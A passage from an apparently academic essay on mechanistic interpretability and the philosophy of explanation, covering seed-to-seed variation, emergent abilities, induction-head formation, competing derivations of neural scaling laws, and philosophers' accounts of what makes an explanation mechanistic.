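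Variation between training runs matters for a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger. Some researchers think a model needs a certain size to have such an ability. Others, notably Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argue that most jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that gets 39 out of 40 digits right. Zhao and colleagues think many jumps are real for an individual run, but that what changes as networks grow is often the share of runs that succeed.

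In the addition task, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high at a particular model size. The average accuracy rose more smoothly, and so, mostly, did the share of runs with accuracy above 20 per cent. The most common accuracy can jump in this way when runs fall into two groups, one that fails and one that succeeds. If the share of successful runs rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the most common result changes from failure to success.

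One change was sudden. No run succeeded in the smallest networks, but some did once the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. "The size at which networks can do this" may therefore mean the size at which success becomes possible or the size at which it becomes usual, and a researcher with one run per size is likely to find neither.

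To check that scoring wasn't responsible for the groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit of the answer. The runs still fell into groups. They did so as well in two tasks with language, each with 80 seeds in the main experiments:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** The researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, reset parts of the last layers to random values and trained the models further. With the right mixture of training text, some runs of the model with half a billion weights learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero.
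- **Forming questions.** Small transformers learned to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Some always moved the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English requires, and others always moved the first auxiliary in the sentence.

In the multiple-choice experiment, the distribution of ordinary training loss across the same 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have had no reason to suspect that the runs differed so much in capability.

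The two groups differ in their scores, however, and Zhao and colleagues didn't look for the circuits behind those scores. Networks in the successful group may use different mechanisms, just as networks can learn modular addition with either the clock or the pizza algorithm. The question-forming task comes closest to identifying a mechanism, because scores near 0 and 100 per cent correspond to two known rules, but the scores don't show how a network implements its rule. The Qwen2.5 experiment also resembles full pretraining only loosely, since every run started from the same pretrained model.

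### Reading a mechanism off an average curve

If failed runs score zero, the average accuracy of a set of runs is

average = (share of runs that succeed) × (average accuracy of successful runs).

Suppose that 25 per cent of small networks succeed at a task, with an average accuracy of 60 per cent, and that 50 per cent of larger networks succeed, with an average accuracy of 80 per cent. If failed networks score zero, the overall average rises from 15 to 40 per cent. It would have risen to 30 per cent if only the share of successful networks had changed, and to 20 per cent if only their accuracy had. Someone who saw only the overall average might mistakenly look for a circuit that works more than two and a half times as well in the larger networks, when accuracy among successful networks rose only from 60 to 80 per cent.

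The share of runs that learn a task and the average accuracy of those runs can move in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size. As the networks got wider, average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose, but the average among runs that learned to count improved throughout. Over the widths where the overall average fell, fewer networks learned to count as width increased.

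With one run at each size, chance can produce almost any curve. Suppose the share of successful runs rises steadily over five sizes, from 20 to 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent, and that a researcher trains one network at each size. There is a 42 per cent chance that she sees a single clean jump from failure to success, and it could come between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 55 per cent chance that performance goes up and down. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of pattern in their own data: for some seeds, accuracy on the counting task leapt at one size, and for others it rose almost in a straight line. (Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.)

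Averaging across runs can also hide sudden changes during training. If 100 networks each form a circuit instantly, but at points spread evenly between 1 and 5 billion tokens, their average performance rises in a straight line over that period, even though each network improves abruptly. The average changes abruptly only if the runs change at nearly the same time. Aoyama's repeated runs with different seeds suggest that networks trained with the same recipe form induction heads at similar times, so for induction heads the average curve is a reasonable guide to a single run.

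A curve can therefore be smooth even when each run either has a mechanism or lacks it, and it can jump even when the share of runs with the mechanism changes only slightly. We need the distribution of scores over seeds to tell which is happening. To learn whether the successful runs share a mechanism, we would also have to examine the internals of many of those networks and decide whether their mechanisms match using a criterion that doesn't depend on their scores.

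### What explains the share

As with circuit A in the invented example of 100 runs, explaining the share means explaining how the mechanism arises in training, not how it works. Write w for the random starting weights, d for the random order of the data and F(w, d) for the finished network. Then

share = P(F(w, d) contains the mechanism),

where the probability is over w and d. The finished mechanism enters only as the thing we check for. Everything that makes the probability large or small is in F, which depends on the training data, the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts the weights.

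Experiments can establish such causes by changing one and counting again. In the question-forming task, the training questions fit both rules. The rules give different results only for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary instead gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Zhao and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed the training sentences that the networks only had to repeat. Some of these had a clause nested in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", and others had a simpler structure.

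When 10 per cent of the repeated sentences were of the nested kind, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. But individual seeds scored either 0 per cent or 80 to 100 per cent. Even when all the repeated sentences were nested, some networks still learned the wrong rule. The data changed how often each rule formed but did not determine which one formed in a given run. Millière and Buckner's definition allows for this kind of cause because it includes changes to a probability distribution.

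The size of the network and its data can act on the same share:

| What Zhao and colleagues trained | Setting | How the runs were distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, half a billion weights | 5% multiple-choice data | Most near zero |
| Same model | 10% multiple-choice data | Two groups, one near zero and one at or above guessing |
| Same model | More than 20% multiple-choice data | All around or above guessing |
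| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 10% multiple-choice data | All around or above guessing |
| Question-forming network, three layers | 90% nested sentences | One group, around 70% accuracy |
| Same design, six layers | 90% nested sentences | Two groups, most at 100% and some at 0% |

In the question-forming task, the three-layer networks mostly followed neither rule consistently, while the six-layer networks nearly always followed one of them, so adding layers didn't simply make success more common.

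Aoyama and colleagues changed the data to see whether induction heads form at all. They controlled how often the start of an earlier pair of word-pieces came up again (frequency) and how often its old partner then followed (reliability). They trained 60 networks, one for each combination. Heads formed when the two values were high enough, and the fitted boundary was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

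If the first half of an earlier pair recurs at 10 per cent of positions, the boundary for forming induction heads lies at a reliability of about 37 per cent. At 1 per cent of positions, it lies at about 89 per cent. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10 per cent and a reliability of 90 per cent, but not when these values were swapped, although the same number of pairs repeat in both cases.

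Repetition wasn't sufficient either. In artificial languages where each word-piece was independent of the one before, the attention measure detected no induction heads, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Near the boundary, whether heads formed depended on other properties of the language, such as whether a few word-pieces were very common and most were rare, as in real text. With only one network per combination, we can't tell whether the boundary is sharp or a zone where heads form with some seeds and not others.

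Knowing how a mechanism works partly explains its frequency, because we can work out where the frequency should be zero. An induction circuit needs information about the preceding word-piece, so it can't form in an ordinary one-layer network. It is useful only if earlier pairs predict later ones, so we shouldn't expect it to form where they don't. Olsson and colleagues used the first fact to design their intervention, which worked as they predicted. But knowing how the circuit works doesn't explain why the boundary has an exponent of −0.378, or why a recipe that makes a mechanism possible produces it in half of the runs rather than a tenth.

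Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the starting weights and the order of the data influence which skill wins. This fits the finding that the larger Qwen2.5 model needed less multiple-choice data, but it doesn't yet predict what share of networks will learn each skill. In modular addition, researchers can derive the expected distribution of frequencies from a symmetry of the task, without training any networks. No such symmetry relates the two rules for forming questions, so researchers have to train many networks and count how many learn each rule. Even with 80 runs, the standard error of the estimated share is 5.6 percentage points if the true share is one half.

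## Deriving scaling laws from mechanisms

Researchers can count how many training runs produce a network with a given mechanism, but such counts don't yield a scaling law. In the formula L = E + A/N^α, the floor E is the uncertainty in the text that would remain however good the model was, and L − E is the excess loss.

Scaling laws are the hardest regularities to explain mechanistically. The models on one curve share no weights, differ in depth and width, and may use different attention heads for the same algorithm. Yet a formula with three constants fits their losses well. The exponent varies from task to task, and *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites measurements between 0.07 and 0.35 for loss against compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A tenfold increase in compute leaves 85 per cent of the excess loss when the exponent is 0.07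 and 45 per cent when it is 0.35.

Compared with smaller models, larger models might have more mechanisms, better mechanisms, or different mechanisms. Researchers have derived a scaling law from each of the first two possibilities.

### More skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that larger models have more mechanisms. They conjectured that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, or "quanta", such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assumed that the frequencies with which skills help prediction follow a power law. If k is a skill's place in the order, the share of word-pieces that it helps to predict is

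p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. With α at 0.5, the 100th skill helps a thousandth as often as the first.

Suppose that each word-piece depends on a single skill, and that its loss is b if the model lacks the skill and a if the model has it. A model with the first n skills then has excess loss only where it needs one of the others:

L_n − a = (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ (b − a) n^−α / [α ζ(α+1)].

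The sum is approximately the integral of k^−(α+1) from n upwards, which equals n^−α/α, so the excess loss is a power law in the number of skills, n.

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, C, a model with N weights has room for N/C skills, and its excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network needs τ examples to learn a skill. Skill k comes up about Dp_k times in D examples, so the last skill learned, n, satisfies Dp_n = τ. The number of skills therefore grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

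With α at 0.5, doubling model size doubles the number of skills and multiplies the excess loss by 0.71. Doubling the data adds only 59 per cent more skills, because each new skill is rarer than the last, and multiplies the excess loss by 0.79. The derivation therefore links the exponents for model size and data, which researchers usually fit separately, and it would be wrong if the data exponent were larger.

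The power law comes entirely from the assumption about frequencies. If each skill helped half as often as the one before it, the excess loss would halve with every new skill, so it would fall exponentially. Michaud and colleagues therefore derive a power law in loss across models from an assumed power law in how often skills help within text. This doesn't seem entirely circular, because we could in principle measure the skill frequencies without training models of several sizes. But the explanation is only as good as the evidence that such skills exist and have those frequencies.

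### A task with known skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a task whose skills they had designed. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own three bits among the remaining 100, and the network must work out whether the number of 1s among those three is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies fell as k^−1.4, so the predicted exponents were 0.4 for network size and about 0.29 for data.

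They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and separately varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. On each subtask, the loss stayed high until the network or training set reached a certain size, then dropped. It mostly dropped first on the common subtasks. The smooth curve was an average over these drops, much as an average over seeds can be smooth when each run changes abruptly.

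The results for network size were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's starting weights influence which subtasks it learns, so that even in this experiment it doesn't learn them strictly in order of frequency. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a scaling law, but text may not divide into skills in this way.

### Looking for skills in language models

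They then measured the losses of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (excluding embeddings), on about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model didn't fit, and they left it out when they calculated the exponent.

On the toy task, losses fell into two groups, one for skills the model had and one for skills it lacked, but the losses on individual word-pieces didn't split this way. Losses near zero were by far the most common, though most of the average loss came from word-pieces with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the models gave the right answer a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

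Some tokens became predictable at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics to call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many, which a model acquires at different sizes. Polygenic predictions would reconcile gradual improvement with discrete skills, but we'd also expect gradual improvement if there were no discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues admit that modeling scaling as fundamentally smooth might be simpler. With only one training run per size, the abrupt improvements could also be noise.

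Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find the skills. The gradient for a word-piece lists how much a small change in each weight would change the loss on it. If two word-pieces have similar gradients, the model probably uses some of the same parts to predict both. The team grouped 10,000 word-pieces by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest model, and many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing numbered sequences, with a different number to predict each time. A cluster shows that the model has such a skill but not how the skill works.

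If cluster sizes reflect how often the model needs each skill, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of −(α+1), or −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result agrees with the theory, but it is a weak test because an uncertainty of even 0.2 allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the excess loss takes about five times as many weights if α is 0.44, and about 34 million times as many if it is 0.04.

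Another problem is that Michaud and colleagues used only word-pieces that the model predicted correctly with a probability above 90 per cent, whereas the scaling curve depends mostly on those that models predict badly. The frequencies of skills that a small model has already mastered may not be much of a guide to the skills that larger models go on to learn.

They also had to choose the number of clusters, which raises the question of grain again. Here the choice may matter less than it did for counting circuits. If we split every skill into ten equally common parts, the frequencies still fall with the same exponent. But the exponent changes if rare skills split into more parts than common ones. For example, if the kth most common skill splits into k equally common parts, an α of 0.5 becomes 0.25, provided that each part takes up the same number of weights. The original skills can't also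 all take up the same number of weights, so to know which exponent is right we'd have to find out how many weights each skill takes up.

### Less interference

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from a different limit on what a model can hold. A language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 word-pieces, but its width, the number of activations at each position, is at most a few thousand. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so if a model represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

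Liu and colleagues studied this in a small network that compresses a long list of features x into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

y = ReLU(W Wᵀ x + b).

Row i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If only feature j is present, the reconstruction of feature i should be zero, but it includes a term proportional to the overlap W_i · W_j. The loss is the squared error, so it grows with the square of the overlap.

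The size of a typical overlap follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If we take a direction of length 1 and measure it along m perpendicular axes, the squares of its components add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions is therefore also 1/m on average. With 100 dimensions a typical overlap is 0.1, and with 400 it is 0.05. Careful packing can't improve on this much. Among ν directions, at least one pair must overlap by

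√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))],

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. If overlaps cause most of the loss, doubling the width should halve it.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights towards zero. With strong decay, the network represented only the most common features and ignored the rest. Its loss was then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, essentially as in Michaud's model. The loss follows a power law in width only if the feature frequencies follow a power law in rank. If the k-th most common feature has frequency proportional to k^−s, the loss falls with width with exponent s − 1.

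When they reversed the decay so that it pushed every direction towards a length of 1, the network represented nearly all the features. The exponent was then close to 1 whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight line. It rose only when the frequencies fell very steeply, roughly as max{1, 2(s − 1)}. (They can explain both values in this rule, but they found the rule itself by fitting it to their results.) The difference between the two regimes is large:

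| How fast feature frequencies fall | Effect of doubling the width if the network ignores rare features | Effect if it represents all of them |
|---|---|---|
| k^−1.2 | Loss × 0.87 | Loss × 0.50 |
| k^−1.5 | Loss × 0.71 | Loss × 0.50 |
| k^−2 | Loss × 0.50 | Loss × 0.25 |

The table suggests an experiment in which researchers change the training text to raise the exponent of the frequencies from 1.2 to 1.5. The scaling curve should become steeper if the loss comes from missing skills and keep its slope if the loss comes from interference.

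The two theories also differ on how a model's predictions of individual tokens should improve with scale. Under the missing-skills account, each skill should appear at a particular model size. Under the superposition account, interference shrinks a little with every increase in width. This fits the many tokens whose predictions improve gradually, but doesn't obviously explain the few whose predictions improve all at once.

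### Superposition in real models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each word-piece as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. Word-piece frequencies fall with an exponent close to 1, well within the range where their small network gave an exponent of 1 in width. They fitted the language models' losses with a different floor for each family and each test text, and found an exponent in width of 0.91 ± 0.04.

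The result about overlaps is a weak test, because random directions would pass it too. The fitted exponent is better evidence because it is close to 1 and holds across model families built by different organisations, though the stated margin of error doesn't quite reach 1.

But a model's loss also depends on the layers that process the features, and wider models usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues have no formula for the loss from limited depth, but they expect it to shrink at a similar rate because designers try to balance width and depth. An exponent near 1 could therefore reflect depth as well as superposition. They also varied the amount of superposition only in the small network, not in a language model. They mention newer designs that force directions to have the same length and that train faster, which is suggestive but has other possible explanations.

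Scaling laws usually use the number of weights, not width. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of weights grows as width to the power of 2.52. An exponent of 1 in width therefore corresponds to an exponent of 1/2.52, or about 0.40, in the number of weights. The measured exponent is 0.35 ± 0.02.

The figure of 2.52 reflects how engineers chose to enlarge their models. The number of weights is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width. If the loss depended only on width, and was inversely proportional to it, engineers who kept the depth fixed would find an exponent of 0.5 in weights, and those who increased depth in proportion to width would find 0.33. A scaling exponent may therefore partly reflect design habits, which studying circuits would not reveal.

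An exponent of 0.35 is compatible with the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, because the two describe different quantities. The larger value applies to the excess loss, which is the loss minus its floor, and the smaller one applies to the whole loss. Suppose the floor is 2 and a model's excess loss is 1. With an exponent of 0.35, a model ten times larger has an excess loss of 0.45, so the whole loss falls from 3 to 2.45. A power law without a floor that passes through these two points has an exponent of 0.09.

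This matters for the search for skills because Michaud's derivation is about the excess loss. If the right exponent for the Pythia models is nearer 0.35, the clusters should have had a slope of about −1.35 instead of −1.083. The measured slope of −1.24 is compatible with both.

### Starting from the text

Some researchers have derived scaling laws without referring to anything a network has learned. In 2022, Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved a model that has a scaling law even though its features are random and fixed, and training only adjusts how the output combines them. In related models, the loss exponent is again s − 1, but s now describes how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one direction to the next. So a power law in the loss, even one with the exponent from Michaud's formula, isn't evidence that a network has acquired discrete skills.

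*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) goes further and predicts the value of the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculate it from two measurements of a body of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is seen. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the data-scaling curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models they trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

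Two such measurements could determine an exponent. The sampling noise in a correlation estimated from D examples shrinks as 1/√D. If correlations fall with distance t as t^−β, the usable context, meaning the distance over which they exceed the noise, grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the remaining uncertainty falls with the length t of usable context as t^−γ, the excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, four times as much data doubles the usable context and multiplies the excess loss by 0.71.

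Neither measurement describes the network's circuits, and the prediction held for two network architectures. But this kind of argument assumes that the network can use whatever information the data contains. A network that could see only the last two tokens would soon stop improving, even if longer stretches of text contained more useful information. Mechanisms that use distant context, such as induction heads, presumably help real models follow the predicted curve. The theory also applies only when data is scarce, so it doesn't give the exponent for model size.

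*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) traces the power law to older facts about language. Zipf's law is that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It leads to Heaps' law, that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a text four times as long has twice as many different words. Hilberg's hypothesis is a similar claim about entropy, a measure of how much information a text contains. Given further assumptions at each step, limits on data, weights or compute then produce a scaling law. The paper doesn't explain why the entropy of language should follow a power law or why the exponents have the values they do.

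Nobody has settled which of these theories is right. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Michaud, say that we still don't know why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Their candidate explanations include superposition and power laws in the structure of tasks, and they add that the exponent may depend on the network's design and the training procedure as well as on the data. They regard Cagnetta's result as progress but don't think any existing theory can reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings.

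### Whether the derivations are mechanistic

Neither Michaud's derivation nor Liu's requires knowing what any mechanism does. If we replaced the skill of continuing numbered sequences with another skill that was equally common and took up as many weights, the predicted curve would stay the same. Both derivations therefore look like the minimal-model explanations that Batterman and Rice defend, in which most details don't matter.

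But both derivations also depend on claims about the inside of a network that could be false. Michaud's requires skills that are discrete, need equal resources and are learned in order of frequency. Liu's requires a network that represents nearly all its features in overlapping directions. These claims concern how a network's parts are organised, so either derivation, if its claims were true, would be a constitutive explanation by Siegel and Craver's standard, though an incomplete one. The two descriptions are compatible. Michaud can leave out the content of a skill because of how he assumes the skills are organised, just as we can leave out the shape of an ion channel's pore once we know that the channels are independent.

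If the skills depended on one another, their content would matter again. A network might need to recognise numbers before it could learn to add them, and a common skill might be learned only after a rarer one it depends on. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may form a hierarchy like this. If they do, we'd have to work out which skills depend on which before we could derive the curve, and that would take ordinary mechanistic work.

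Philosophers who insist that the parts of a mechanism must interact would probably prefer Liu's superposition account, in which the loss comes from features interfering with one another. The loss in Michaud's model is an aggregate, because it is a sum over skills that don't affect one another. But the 1/m scaling in Liu's model comes from geometry and would hold for almost any set of crowded directions, whatever the features were.

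Michaud's derivation also helps explain why models lie close to the curve, at least when data is the limit. In an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, a network learns a feature if it occurs even once in the training data, which makes the loss vary a good deal between training sets. A feature that occurs 0.5 times on average will turn up in 39 per cent of training sets, and one that occurs 1.5 times on average will turn up in 78 per cent. If a network instead needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it will almost never learn one that occurs 50 times on average and will almost always learn one that occurs 150 times. The boundary between learned and unlearned skills is much sharper, so different training sets give nearly the same loss. This doesn't explain why the largest Pythia model departed from the curve, and Michaud and colleagues don't identify the reasons.

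Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that the curve is worth explaining for its own sake. They distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They think the weak hypothesis is easy to test but uninteresting, because people care about scaling laws only for the abilities that supposedly come with lower loss. The strong hypothesis matters more, but they think it can't be falsified as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

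"Uninteresting" seems too harsh, since engineers use these curves to decide how large a model to train. But the complaint applies to the derivations, because they don't depend on what the skills are, so we can't use them to predict which abilities a larger model will have.

Researchers could at least use the quantization model to predict when a particular skill should appear, but they would first have to identify the skill and measure how often it helps to predict text. With α at 0.5, a skill that is an eighth as common as another comes four times as far down the order, so a network needs four times as many weights to learn it, or eight times as many examples. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for this kind of exact prediction. Zhao's experiments with many seeds suggest that the forecast for any single training run would still be a probability.

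## What interpretability researchers and philosophers have said

Several position papers discuss whether mechanisms can explain regularities across inputs, training runs and models, but each addresses only part of the question. Philosophers have mostly asked what it takes to explain one network, and the researchers who study averages and curves seldom ask whether their explanations are mechanistic. Trott comes closest to addressing the whole question, because he asks what we can infer from a finding about one network about networks that nobody has examined.

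### Samples of networks

Trott uses an old distinction between idiographic research, which describes particular cases, and nomothetic research, which looks for general truths. He thinks interpretability researchers want general truths, although they usually examine one model at a time. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, and companies and research groups built the existing models for their own purposes. Generalising from these models risks a mistake similar to the one psychologists made when they drew conclusions about human thinking mostly from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

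The problem is worse for claims about how common a mechanism is than for claims that it exists. Suppose researchers find a circuit in 27 of 36 models. If they had drawn the 36 at random from all language models, they could infer that about 60 to 90 per cent of language models have the circuit. If all 36 belong to one family trained on the same text, as Trott's 36 Pythia models do, the researchers cannot calculate a margin of error for language models in general.

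Trott answers the objection that interpretability doesn't need to generalise with a passage from Chris Olah and colleagues, who started much of this research. They write that if networks share their circuits, researchers can catalogue them once, like chemical elements. Otherwise, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Trott also considers the objection that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model separately, and answers that researchers would still need a theory to describe how all those models differ. He could have added that a large collection of automatically discovered circuits would show how often each one occurs, and that those frequencies would need explaining too.

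Trott mainly asks whether a mechanism recurs, not whether it explains a quantitative result. In his experiment, he treats the mechanism itself as the thing to explain. Attention to the preceding token rises more steeply during training and reaches a higher peak in larger Pythia models, and he wants to trace such differences to how the models were designed and trained.

### What philosophers take from the theory of mechanisms

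Kästner and Crook want to explain how a trained system works as a whole. They contrast this with most work on explainable AI, in which each tool answers a narrow question, such as which parts of an image influenced a decision. They take three research strategies from philosophers such as William Bechtel. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition reconstructs the system from what researchers have learned.

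Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit of about 50,000 weights that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found that early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and even later ones respond to complete curves. One of the researchers then used this account to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and the new detector responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have failed it.

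They don't discuss whether a mechanism has to work regularly. They do require researchers to look for "robust" patterns, but they check robustness by combining several sources of evidence and ruling out rival explanations. A pattern can pass those checks and still occur in only one network.

They do hope that insights from one language model will transfer to others. They base this partly on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which implies that systems able to do complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar ways of doing them. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, warned that harder tasks leave room for more kinds of solution. The evidence doesn't settle this yet. Simon and colleagues cite studies in which networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks get larger and better, but they add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers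 measure similarity.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism to an image classifier. The classifier has a starting condition (an image and a set of weights), a series of activities in successive layers, and a finishing condition (a probability for each label). He says that under stable conditions this sequence shows the "deterministic regularity" of a genuine mechanism.

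Determinism satisfies the regularity requirement too easily. Every trained network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and so does a table that lists an output for every possible input. A classifier also mislabels some images as regularly as it labels others correctly. We can't infer from this kind of regularity how often the classifier is correct, or how often another training run would produce the same circuit.

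Millière and Buckner can largely avoid the issue because their interventionist definition lets researchers establish a cause in a single network without settling how far the result extends to others.

### Explanations that the definition leaves out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions that its explanations must meet:

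- Model-level: it explains the network itself, not the software around it, such as a chatbot's web search.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a chain of causes from beginning to end without gaps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations that cite general laws and with statistical explanations, which show only that one thing changes the probability of another.

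Averages over inputs fit this definition fairly well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that we want to explain how networks generalise, and researchers usually measure generalisation by average performance on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a faithful explanation relative to a distribution of inputs. Its intermediate steps have to match the network's activations on those inputs, so giving the right outputs isn't enough.

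The other two populations fit less well. A scaling law and the share of seeds that form a circuit are both properties of a group of models, so it is hard to see how an explanation of a single model could account for either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't draw this conclusion, and they say that research outside the definition can still be useful.

The ontic condition may also exclude some quantitative theories of training. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking by supposing that the circuit that generalises is more efficient than the one that memorises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify this explanation as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. By the same standard, Michaud's derivation of scaling laws would presumably fail until someone identified the skills inside a network. This demand for evidence seems reasonable, but it seems a poor reason to exclude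 such theories from the field, since researchers often propose a quantity before they know what it corresponds to.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. For example, the invented circuits A and C have the same average faithfulness, so either would do for someone who wants to know the average, but only A would do for someone who wants to predict individual answers.

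### Precision, unification and laws

In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list about a dozen virtues that make one explanation better than another. The two that bear most directly on quantities and populations are precision and unification, which they also call scope. An explanation is precise if it concentrates its predictions on a few possibilities. It unifies observations if it connects them, beyond what it says about each one separately. For an explanation H and observations x₁ to xₙ, they define

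precision = E[log P(x₁, …, xₙ | H)]

power = E[Σ log P(xᵢ | H)]

unification = precision − power.

E is the average we would expect if H were true. With base-2 logarithms, the units are bits. Values closer to zero mean greater precision.

Suppose we train 100 networks and record which of them form a circuit. One explanation implies that each network forms it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Its precision and power are both −88 bits, so its unification is zero. A rival implies that either all the networks form the circuit or none do, with equal probability. Its precision is −1 bit and its power is −100 bits, so its unification is 99 bits.

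The rival explanation scores much better on both precision and unification, but it doesn't predict whether the share of networks that form the circuit will be 0 or 100 per cent. The first explanation predicts that 30 of the 100 networks will form it, give or take about five, but scores badly because it doesn't predict which ones. If we treat the total as a single observation, the first explanation's precision improves to about −4.2 bits, compared with −6.7 for a prediction that treats every total from 0 to 100 as equally likely. An explanation of a frequency can therefore score well under these definitions, but only if we decide in advance to explain the frequency rather than the individual runs. The example also shows that explaining a stable frequency doesn't require unification, since a total can be stable because its parts vary independently, as with ion channels.

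*Evaluating Explanations* finds that circuit research does poorly on unification and on lawfulness (appeal to general principles). Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to describing every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

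They therefore recommend looking for laws, even though they distinguish mechanistic explanations from explanations by law. These positions are compatible if laws supplement mechanisms instead of replacing them. In modular addition, for instance, the circuit explains how a network adds, and the logarithmic rule explains why so few frequencies are enough.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues agree that the field lacks laws, and they propose to look for them in a separate discipline alongside interpretability, a quantitative theory of training that they call learning mechanics. They describe interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

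The name refers to mechanics in the physicist's sense, the study of how forces move objects, and not to the philosophers' mechanisms. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights, one step at a time. In the simplest case, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where θₜ is the list of weights after t steps, L is the loss and ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Researchers know this equation exactly and can record every quantity in it. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact, so the theory aims at a few aggregate statistics, much as a theory of gases ignores the path of each molecule.

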